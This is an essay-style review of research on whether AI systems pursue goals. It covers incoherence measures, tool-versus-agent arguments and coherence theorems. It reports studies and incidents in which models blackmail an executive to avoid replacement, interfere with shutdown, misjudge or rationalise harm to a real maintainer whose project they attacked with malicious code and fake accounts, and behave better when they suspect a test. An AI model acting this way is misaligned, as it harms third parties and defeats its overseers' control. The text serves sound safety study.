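*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A *policy* is the rule linking what a system observes to what it does. If the hospital reversed its queue, so that nurses saw the patients with the lowest scores first, a program that aimed to keep patients with interpreters waiting would begin to give them high scores. The triage program would keep giving them low scores, so it is not an agent under this definition.

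Whether a system passes the test can depend on when it has a chance to adapt. Krueger and colleagues' two-number predictor passes only if its training process counts as part of the system, because that process would have kept different numbers if high guesses had not made the task easier. Anyone who reports that a model passed should say whether its weights were fixed during the test.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a matter of degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They ask how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. In the simplest case, a system chooses once among n options, and U(a) measures how well option a serves the supposed goal. The assumption is that the system picks a with a probability proportional to exp(βU(a)), where β expresses how strongly it favours better options. One finds the β that predicts best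 and compares the result with treating all options as equally likely:

G(U) = max over β of E[log₂ P_β(a) − log₂(1/n)].

A system that picks the better of two options 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits. One that always picks it scores 1 bit, the maximum, and one that picks at random scores 0.

A habit can also produce a high score. The triage program always ranks patients with interpreters low, and they do wait longer, so the goal of making them wait predicts its choices perfectly. If the hospital reversed the queue on half of all days and the program still ranked these patients low, the goal would predict only half of its choices, and the score would fall to zero. The measure can distinguish a habit from a goal only if the situations vary enough for the two to lead to different behaviour.

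Such tests are harder to apply to language models because nobody knows in advance which goals to try. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) used the goal stated in the prompt. It measured what each model could do on small sub-tasks, estimated how well the model would perform the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this estimate with its actual performance. Most models fell short of the estimate. The gap was fairly consistent across tasks, and urging the models to try harder changed it only moderately. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied how long models keep to an assigned goal. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated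 with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text.

So the models of 2025 pursued assigned goals, though imperfectly. Neither study looked for goals that nobody had assigned.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the matter through errors. If a model is pursuing the wrong goal, they reasoned, it should fail in the same way each time, whereas a "hot mess" fails differently each time. They put the same question to the same model repeatedly and split its error in two. Let t be the right answer, X the model's answer on one attempt, and m its average answer:

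E[(X − t)²] = (m − t)² + E[(X − m)²].

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the variance as a share of the total error, summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model always makes the same error and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

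Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. Suppose two models estimate the chance that a patient needs intensive care, and the true figure is 50%. Model A's answers average 56% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its squared bias is 36 and its variance is 4, so its error is 40 and its incoherence is 10%. Model B's answers average 51% with a standard deviation of 3 points, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 9 and its error is 10. Model B is 90% incoherent but has a quarter of model A's error. If model B's answers instead averaged 56% with a standard deviation of 18 points, its squared bias would be 36 and its variance would be 324. It would still be 90% incoherent, but its error would be nine times model A's.

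For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this split for probabilities. The bias is −log of the probability that the model's averaged answer gives to the correct option, and the variance measures how far individual answers are from that average. Suppose there are two options, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 90% on one attempt and 10% on the next. Its averaged answer gives that option 50%. The bias is then 0.69 and the variance 0.51, so incoherence is 42%. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

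The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The models answered difficult science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about AI risk, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. For longer tasks, they repaired real software in SWE-bench, which uses unit tests to check the result. Each model generally answered each question at least 30 times.

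For all these models, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, on SWE-bench, with the number of actions. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently on almost every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a stable goal of staying switched on. Harder questions tend to lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with reasoning longer than the median for that question were more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

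The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so the remaining errors were more incoherent. In a survey, some people judged the intelligence of AI systems, animals, humans and organisations, and others judged their coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were rated less coherent.

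Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they expect bias to dominate where the training target itself is badly chosen. Sycophancy and the American health-risk score are failures of that kind.

### The dispute over incoherence

Critics objected that this measure has little to do with goals. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its errors would be almost entirely incoherent, but it could still be pursuing a goal against its user's interests. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The small networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the algorithm,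 not because they had a different goal.

A little algebra supports this objection for tasks that a model either passes or fails. Suppose a model's code passes a certain unit test with probability p, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence is

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

On a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes nine times in ten is 90% incoherent. As a model gets better at such a task, its remaining failures will look less consistent, whatever causes them. This can't easily explain why incoherence rises with reasoning length, because models do worse on the questions they reason about longest, and a lower pass rate would by itself lower their incoherence.

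That result has other possible explanations. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, answers would vary more after longer reasoning because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This fits the original study's GPQA results, where incoherence rose with reasoning length in almost the same way for Qwen3 models of every size, even though the larger ones were more accurate. But it rose at different rates in different model families, so the questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

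A model may also reason for longer on attempts where it is already undecided, which would make the length a symptom of indecision. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused inconsistency, one would expect incoherence to rise. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence more reliably. The variance of o4-mini's averaged answers fell in proportion to the number averaged, while the bias did not change.

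RobertM also thought that the study overstated its results on size. Incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. One of the researchers replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence or size in two of the three main settings, the imitation experiment and the survey. But the survey measured people's impressions, and the imitation experiment used small networks on an artificial task. It remains unclear whether incoherence in language models rises or falls with size.

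One of the researchers conceded in the comments under RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within one attempt fit together. In another comment, the team called parts of the accompanying blog post sloppy and apologised. They revised that post to make clear that they were measuring the share of error due to variance, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

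They argued that if a model has almost no bias, any unwanted goal it pursues will differ from one run to the next, which is much safer than pursuing the same one every time. On this view, a model that schemed against its developers would consistently achieve the same unwanted outcome, and so would show up as bias. That is right for a model that schemes at every opportunity, but one that schemed in one run out of ten would be 90% incoherent by the formula above, even if all its actions within that run served one end. The consistency of errors within a single attempt matters more to whether a model can oppose its principal, and the study did not measure it.

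### Agents in simulated companies

Evidence about single attempts comes from models that act over many steps. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 models from several developers in simulated company roles, each with a harmless business goal and the ability to read and send email. Depending on the version, the company planned to replace the model, had a new strategy that conflicted with the model's goal, or both. The scenarios were designed so that harmful conduct was more or less the only way for the model to keep its position or achieve its goal.

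Models from every developer tested sometimes took the harmful option. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from company emails that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models almost never resorted to blackmail when the company kept its strategy and did not threaten to replace them. Directly instructing them not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

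This looks much more like goal pursuit than the triage program's bias does. The models blackmailed people when there was something to gain, not indiscriminately, and many described the threat in their reasoning as a way to prevent the replacement. The coordination argument also supports this reading, because unrelated errors would hardly ever combine to find the compromising fact, connect it with the decision and write to the right person at the right time.

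But the scenario also reads like a story, and a model trained on human writing may have continued it as a thriller writer would. Removing the threat of replacement can't separate these explanations, because it takes away both the model's motive and the story's plot. An experimenter could instead keep the affair, the threat and the tight deadline but make clear that the executive no longer had any say in the replacement. A model that used blackmail to avoid being replaced would then have no reason to try it, while one that was continuing the story might still do so.

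Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had been playing along with what it took to be fiction, one would expect the reverse. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and whatever led the model to think it was being tested may also have made it more careful. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

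### Unclear instructions about shutdown

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on working, even when they were instructed to allow the shutdown.

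In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested their suspicion that conflicting instructions explained the models' interference with shutdown more simply than self-preservation, which many readers had inferred. The prompt told the model to complete all the problems and also to allow the shutdown, and it could not do both. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if problems remained unsolved, the models they tested stopped interfering. The model reasoning they read was about finishing the assigned work, not staying in existence.

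This is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in those models, because a model that wanted above all to keep running would have had as much reason to interfere after the clarification as before it. The models could still have had a goal. A model that removes an obstacle in order to finish its problems is choosing actions for their outcome, in this case one that its user requested. It misjudged, or had to guess, how much the user wanted the work finished compared with everything else.

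Ambiguity does not explain all of the behaviour. When Schlatter and colleagues varied the wording, some models still interfered with shutdown after being explicitly told not to, in one configuration 97% of the time. The rate depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt stated the instruction, and on whether the prompt suggested that the model would never run again. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules. A single stable goal would explain this sensitivity to wording and position less well than several learned tendencies, such as finishing tasks and following instructions, whose relative strength depends on the prompt.

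### An attack outside a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a more serious case. In a security exercise, models had to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the developer's safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

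During the attack, the model described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. If it sincerely believed this, the attack might have been an honest mistake about the limits of the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet access. Models on long tasks rely on a written summary of their earlier work. The investigators added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model resume its task and, in separate runs, asked it directly about the maintainer.

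With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the investigators added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the six other models compared, all but Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

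So neither a lack of information nor a simple inability to recognise harm can explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it tended to reach whichever conclusion would allow it to continue. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer. In one, Mythos 5 took dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulated world, although the year was 2026. Every invalid argument supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did.

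Errors that all lean one way could also come from a fixed expectation. Most people and projects in security exercises probably are simulated, and training on many such exercises might make a model too ready to assume so. But as Mythos 5 got further into the task, it asserted more often that the maintainer was simulated, without new evidence for this, which fits motivated reasoning better. A more direct test would make the opposite answer convenient. If the rules allowed the model to approach only real people, a model with a fixed expectation would still call the maintainer simulated, while one engaged in motivated reasoning would start finding reasons to think the maintainer was real.

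If Mythos 5 had a goal, it was most likely to get the flag. It repeatedly argued that other ways into the network looked blocked, so it had turned to the maintainer after easier routes failed. Järviniemi and colleagues also think it was probably motivated to complete the assigned task, though they call this hard to analyse and had no detailed information about its training. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, emptied files when a user forgot to give it a tool for deleting them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic was fairly confident such conduct reflected attempts to do the user's task by unwanted means, not an unrelated hidden goal.

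This account fits less well with Mythos 5 continuing its plan to attack the maintainer after it had strong evidence that the maintainer had no connection with the exercise. If there was no connection, the attack was also unlikely to get it the flag. A system that chose its actions purely for their results would probably have dropped the plan at that point, unless it still hoped that computers in the exercise used the maintainer's software. Mythos 5 acted as if it were committed to the plan as well as to the goal. The explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, whereas a system determined to get the flag by any means would have ignored the prohibition. Mythos 5's behavior looks like a strong push to finish the task, held back unreliably by the limits its principals had set.

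To test whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The models also differed in why they stopped. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 may therefore have avoided attacks more because of limited ability than because of restraint.

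The low rates of the later Anthropic models are also hard to interpret because these models often recognised that the exercise was a test of their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs. The later models may have improved, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It might have acted differently if it had thought the targets were real, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way. Much of this evidence also depends on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

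These exercises show how little Hägele and colleagues' measure captures of what a model does within a run. If a run without an attempted delivery counts as correct, and we assume for simplicity that each model's chance of an attempt was the same in every exercise, incoherence would be 40% for Mythos 5, 68% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 would score as the least coherent only because it attacked least often. When it did attack, it still had to choose a target, prepare the code and try to deliver it, and the earlier steps were useful only because they led to the later ones.

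## Does keeping AI as a tool keep it safe?

Mythos 5 could attack a stranger's software project only because it could run commands and reach the internet. If it could only have suggested steps, a person would have had to submit the malicious code, and most people would have refused. Keeping AI as a tool seems to remove much of the danger, even if no one knows what the system is pursuing.

### The map program

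Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, which studied how to make very advanced AI safe. His argument, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky held that the program has no overall quantity to maximise, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver.

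In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to report. He thought they could do this in nearly all existing software, and that people should expect artificial general intelligence to work the same way.

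Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. One was that a tool might have to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is itself an action. He replied that the tool would take its data as given. If it needed more, it could report what to collect and why, and people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. He accepted that a planning tool might be the right design, but denied that calling something a tool makes it safe. A programmer still has to turn the English sentence "Just make suggestions" into an algorithm. Yudkowsky listed four parts that Karnofsky had left unexplained: one that understands what the user wants, one that predicts the consequences of actions, one that finds good plans without trying every possible plan,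 and one that explains the chosen plan. An agent needs most of the same parts, and they can go wrong in a tool too.

He put most weight on the last two. Even a map program cannot try every route. Standard methods estimate the remaining distance and explore promising roads first, and faster versions settle for a route that is nearly the best. The program's shortcuts, as well as the driver's settings, then determine which of the nearly best routes the driver sees. Harder problems need far more powerful search. Researchers took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube position, and they had to invent new mathematics and software. A tool that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs before it reported anything.

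The report might then be impossible to judge. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure a cancer, a biologist may not even be able to confirm that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

### A plan to cut waiting times

Suppose the manager of the hospital with the triage program asks a planning tool to shorten waits in the emergency department. P is the average time between a patient's registration and their first meeting with a doctor, and D is two years of records. The tool can include or leave out each of 40 changes, such as adding a night nurse or moving the X-ray room, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, plans. Simulating a thousand plans a second, it would need about 35 years to try them all, so it starts with a few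 promising plans, varies them and keeps the variants that score better. The tool is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, although it cannot carry out any of the plans itself.

It returns a plan with twelve changes and predicts that the average wait will fall from 120 minutes to 93. The manager can check what the plan costs and whether the new rota is legal. One of the changes is that staff should take over and register ambulance patients only when a doctor is nearly free, which sounds like a way to avoid crowded corridors. But 30 of the hospital's 100 daily patients come by ambulance. Under the plan, they spend 90 minutes outside with the ambulance crew and then 30 minutes indoors, while the other 70 patients still wait 120 minutes. The measured average is

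(70 × 120 + 30 × 30) / 100 = 93 minutes.

The prediction is correct, yet no patient sees a doctor any sooner, and ambulance crews spend 45 hours a day parked at the hospital instead of answering calls. Someone elsewhere in the city may die waiting for them. The tool found a plan that scores well on a proxy, and the manager carried it out. The tool itself did not act or try to deceive anyone. The manager might not have had the chance to notice the problem. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, citing Stuart Armstrong, points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a tool's summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people.

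Searching through more plans can also make the forecast less reliable. Suppose a million plans would all leave waits unchanged, and the simulation misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The plan with the best score will be the one with the largest error in its favor, and on average it will appear to save about 24 minutes. With only three plans, the best would appear to save about 4 minutes on average.

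The manager can guard well against both faults by trying the plan for a fortnight and timing every wait from the patient's arrival. This is an advantage of tools, since an agent that carried out the plan at once would give her no time for a trial. A trial helps less when a plan takes years to show its effects, or when nobody can undo the first step.

### Scoring the plan or the report

A good deal depends on what the tool's score refers to. If U measures the result, the tool might choose the plan a with the highest value of

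E[U | people carry out a],

or it might choose the report r with the highest value of

E[U | the manager reads r].

A commenter on Karnofsky's argument noticed that his description did not settle whether a tool would score plans or reports. If it scores plans, the scores don't depend on whether the manager will agree to them. A report's score does depend on her reaction, so the tool may rank a misleading report that she will act on above an honest one that she will reject.

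Only the tool that scores reports is goal-directed, and an experimenter could tell the two apart by having the manager reject every plan that involves closing a ward. If closing a ward would shorten waits the most, the tool that scores plans will keep recommending it until someone changes its instructions. The tool that scores reports will recommend something else or describe the closure as a merger.

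Developers could build a manipulative tool by accident. If people can't follow a tool's plans, the obvious remedy is to reward it for reports they understand, but training then selects the reports themselves. Yudkowsky relayed a commenter's example of a possible result, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease and the tool reports that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and takes his own life, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the forecast accurate. Rewarding good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs would not solve the problem, because the tool could then tell useful lies.

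Karnofsky's design avoids this problem if one part of the program chooses the plan and a separate, fixed routine displays it. A chat model instead writes the plan and the explanation as a single text. When developers train it on people's ratings, they reward the whole text for how readers respond, and sycophancy is one likely result.

The search can also cause trouble before the tool reports anything. Gwern quotes Nick Bostrom's warning that a sophisticated search might plan how to conduct itself, and might find that it should start by acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who could interrupt it. A tool with a fixed computer and no network connection could not carry out such a plan, but one that runs code and fetches data during the search might be able to. Karnofsky's requirement that the data stay fixed is therefore more important than it first appears.

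### Pressures towards agents

A safe tool protects people only as long as they keep using it as a tool. Karnofsky expected most software to keep making suggestions, because the programs he knew worked that way. Yudkowsky thought this impression came from looking only at the part of software that people see. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, because in most cases getting human advice takes too much effort or adds too little.

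Gwern develops this into an economic argument. People do not want excellent advice about which route to drive, he writes; they want to be at their destination. The person who approves each step also slows everything down. If that person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

When h is one half, making the tool ten times faster makes the job only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to the tool can more than double the job's speed. Removing the person removes this limit, so the owner gains more from letting the tool act on its own as the tool improves.

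Human checking may also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players let the machine choose most moves and picked between the suggestions of several programs. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. A person who cannot improve on the machine's choices adds delay and errors. Chess differs from hospital work, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

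Commercial pressure can change what a system is trained to do, as it did at YouTube. Gwern recounts that YouTube had used a program that predicted which video a user would watch next, then replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of each recommendation. The researcher who led the work called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". The new program still only suggested videos, but its training rewarded it for their effects on users.

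Even Karnofsky's own example, a map program, is less passive than it looks, because so many drivers follow its directions. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. In the textbook version, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one wide road that always takes 45 minutes and one narrow road that takes a minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Now suppose a map program shows everyone an instant shortcut joining the two narrow roads. The fastest route available to each driver now uses both narrow roads, so when the program sends everyone that way, each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before.

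Gwern also argues that systems which can act will become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the level of a blood chemical above which a certain test turns positive, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it learns from randomly chosen samples, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose each sample, it can test the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat with the other half. Ten samples are then enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

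He adds a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do everything a tool can do and more, and with enough data it will learn when acting helps. This shows only that an agent can score at least as well as a tool on whatever its developer measures. The agent may still serve its principal less well, because a system with more options also has more ways to exploit a faulty measure.

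Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of an image to examine and a training program's choice of its next example. Such choices can make a system more capable without giving it any influence over the world. For example, the program that picks ten blood samples doesn't threaten the laboratory. His learning argument therefore gives developers a strong reason to let systems choose what to compute and study, but a weaker one to let them send emails or move money.

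### Coherence arguments

A more theoretical argument holds that high intelligence itself leads to goals. Suppose an AI system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny for a cherry, another for a banana and a third for an apple, ending up where it started but three pennies poorer. *Coherence arguments* start from losses like this one and conclude that an agent that avoids them must act as if it gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and maximised its expected utility. Many people inferred that any very capable AI system would be a goal-directed maximiser.

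Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety, rejected that inference. As Shah (2019) wrote in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, no coherence argument establishes that a system must have goals in the first place. The difficulty is that a utility function can be about anything. For any system at all, let h be everything that has happened so far, let a be an action, and define

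U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Every system maximises this function perfectly, including the triage program and a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. As with the bottle cap's behavioural objective, we can learn nothing about what a system will do from a utility function that can be found for every system.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the logic but thinks it misses a practical pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. This sequence is consistent with some utility function. But if the program's internal workings favour saving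 money and getting better memberships, the program or its makers have a reason to remove the inconsistency. The repaired program will waste less and pursue particular results more consistently. Grace concedes that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, that people remain inconsistent after a very long period of evolution, and that the arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

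*There are no coherence theorems* challenges an earlier step in the argument, denying that the theorems people cite exist in the form they describe. For example, an agent might have no preference between a job in Paris and one in Rome, and so fail to give every outcome a number. It can still avoid the kind of loss in the fruit example if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down.

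Yudkowsky has replied that critics such as Shah misunderstand the argument. He argues that training a system in almost any environment that grades later results will penalise behaviour that goes in circles, and so favour consistent preferences. This is a better argument, but it now assumes that developers grade results. Developers choose whether to train a system on the effects of its outputs, so goal-directedness follows from how they build it and not from intelligence alone. Shah thought developers would quite probably build goal-directed systems by default, for economic reasons. He later thought this more likely, as reinforcement learning came to seem a more probable route to very capable AI.

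### Many bounded services

If goal-directedness is a design choice, other designs should be possible. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single rational mind with a utility function. He proposed *comprehensive AI services*, in which many systems each perform a limited task and together cover what a general intelligence could do. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* summarizes his starting question as what would happen if future AI looked much like current AI, but better. Drexler also disputed the economic argument for agents, and expected narrow tools to outcompete them despite agents' advantages.

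In Shah's example of how such services might fit together, one is trained to produce plans that work over an hour, and another carries out the next step for an hour, then leaves instructions for whatever runs after it. At the hospital, one service might forecast arrivals, a second might draft next week's rota, and a third might look for harm outside the emergency department. The rota service's task ends next week, so it would have no reason to bring about anything next year. The third service might well detect the queue of ambulances, provided its developers had not trained it on the same faulty measure of waiting.

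Each service could still be goal-directed during the hour it runs, as Shah says. A planner and an executor that pass instructions to each other for months may also steer towards a distant result, even if neither would do so alone. Whether the combination is an agent depends on the scaffold that joins them, so inspecting each service separately would not be enough to tell.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's essay, doubted that any of the alternatives was more promising than building an agent with the right goals. Researchers already have theories about goal-directed agents, and he was unsure whether a comparable theory of systems that accept correction could exist. Goal-directed agents are also efficient without extra work, whereas an alternative has to be made both efficient and safe, and competition may push it back towards being an agent. He also worried that designs keeping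 a human in charge would inherit human weaknesses, including changing values, poor cooperation and vulnerability to manipulation.

Shah mostly agreed that these were advantages of goal-directed agents, but was more hopeful about the alternatives. He thought an adequate solution would probably be enough, even without a formal theory. He also argued that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, if its developers can be persuaded that the risk is real. And he pointed out that an agent's goals usually come from the same fallible people. Dai answered that the goals might come from an idealised version of those people, and that the real people could be corrupted before they had a chance to defer to that version.

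Dai's point about people applies to the hospital manager. Leaving her in charge protects the city's ambulances only if she has the time, knowledge and independence to reject a plan that promises to cut her waiting times by a quarter. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, suggested an oracle that would at least not exploit her weaknesses, because its algorithm never models the effects of its own answers. LawZero's proposed predictor develops a similar idea.

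### What developers built

ChatGPT was a tool when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It wrote text, and the person reading it decided what to do. Within months, programmers were putting language models inside loops of ordinary code. This code, called a scaffold, gives the model a task, prompts it for the next command, runs that command, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. The model still only writes text, but the scaffold runs its commands without a person approving each one. In 2011, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether adding a main loop would be enough to turn a tool into an agent, and Karnofsky thought it probably would.

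Developers then changed the training as well. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as a major new stage of training. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding puzzles, and learns to break problems into steps and to go back when an approach fails. AI laboratories now delegate parts of their own research to agents.

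These events support Gwern's economic prediction most clearly. Companies turned capable tools into agents as soon as the agents were useful. His learning argument has also held up fairly well, since training on results became standard, although much of that training uses puzzles rather than action in the world. Karnofsky was right that very general AI could first arrive as software that answers questions, without a program that rewrites itself. He was wrong if he expected it to stay that way, though he had considered that people might build agents in a race for power. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of safe AI, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

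Shah's position fits the order of events. Models became broadly capable by predicting text, before developers trained them heavily on results, so broad ability did not by itself require training towards outcomes. Developers added that training because it was profitable. Drexler's forecast has been less accurate, because companies use one general model for thousands of different jobs instead of building a narrow service for each, though many of those jobs are short and bounded, as he described.

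None of this tests whether tools would have been safer. Companies chose agents for their speed and usefulness, and would have had the same reasons however safe or dangerous tools were. Yudkowsky's worry about plans that people cannot judge also remains untested on a tool that plans far better than people in every field. His worry is weakest where a simple program can check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof, because the user then does not need to follow the reasoning. No such program exists for the hospital's plan. The manager has to decide what to measure before she can tell whether the plan worked, and if she measures time from registration, it will appear to work even in a careful trial.

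## Can a highly capable system be built without goals?

If goal-directedness depends on how developers train a system, as Shah argued, they should be able to build a very capable system without it. The most developed attempt is *Scientist AI*, which LawZero's researchers proposed in 2025. Bengio and colleagues worked out a formal safety argument for it in 2026. The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement about the world and returns the probability that it is true. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the ideal predictor to the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree.

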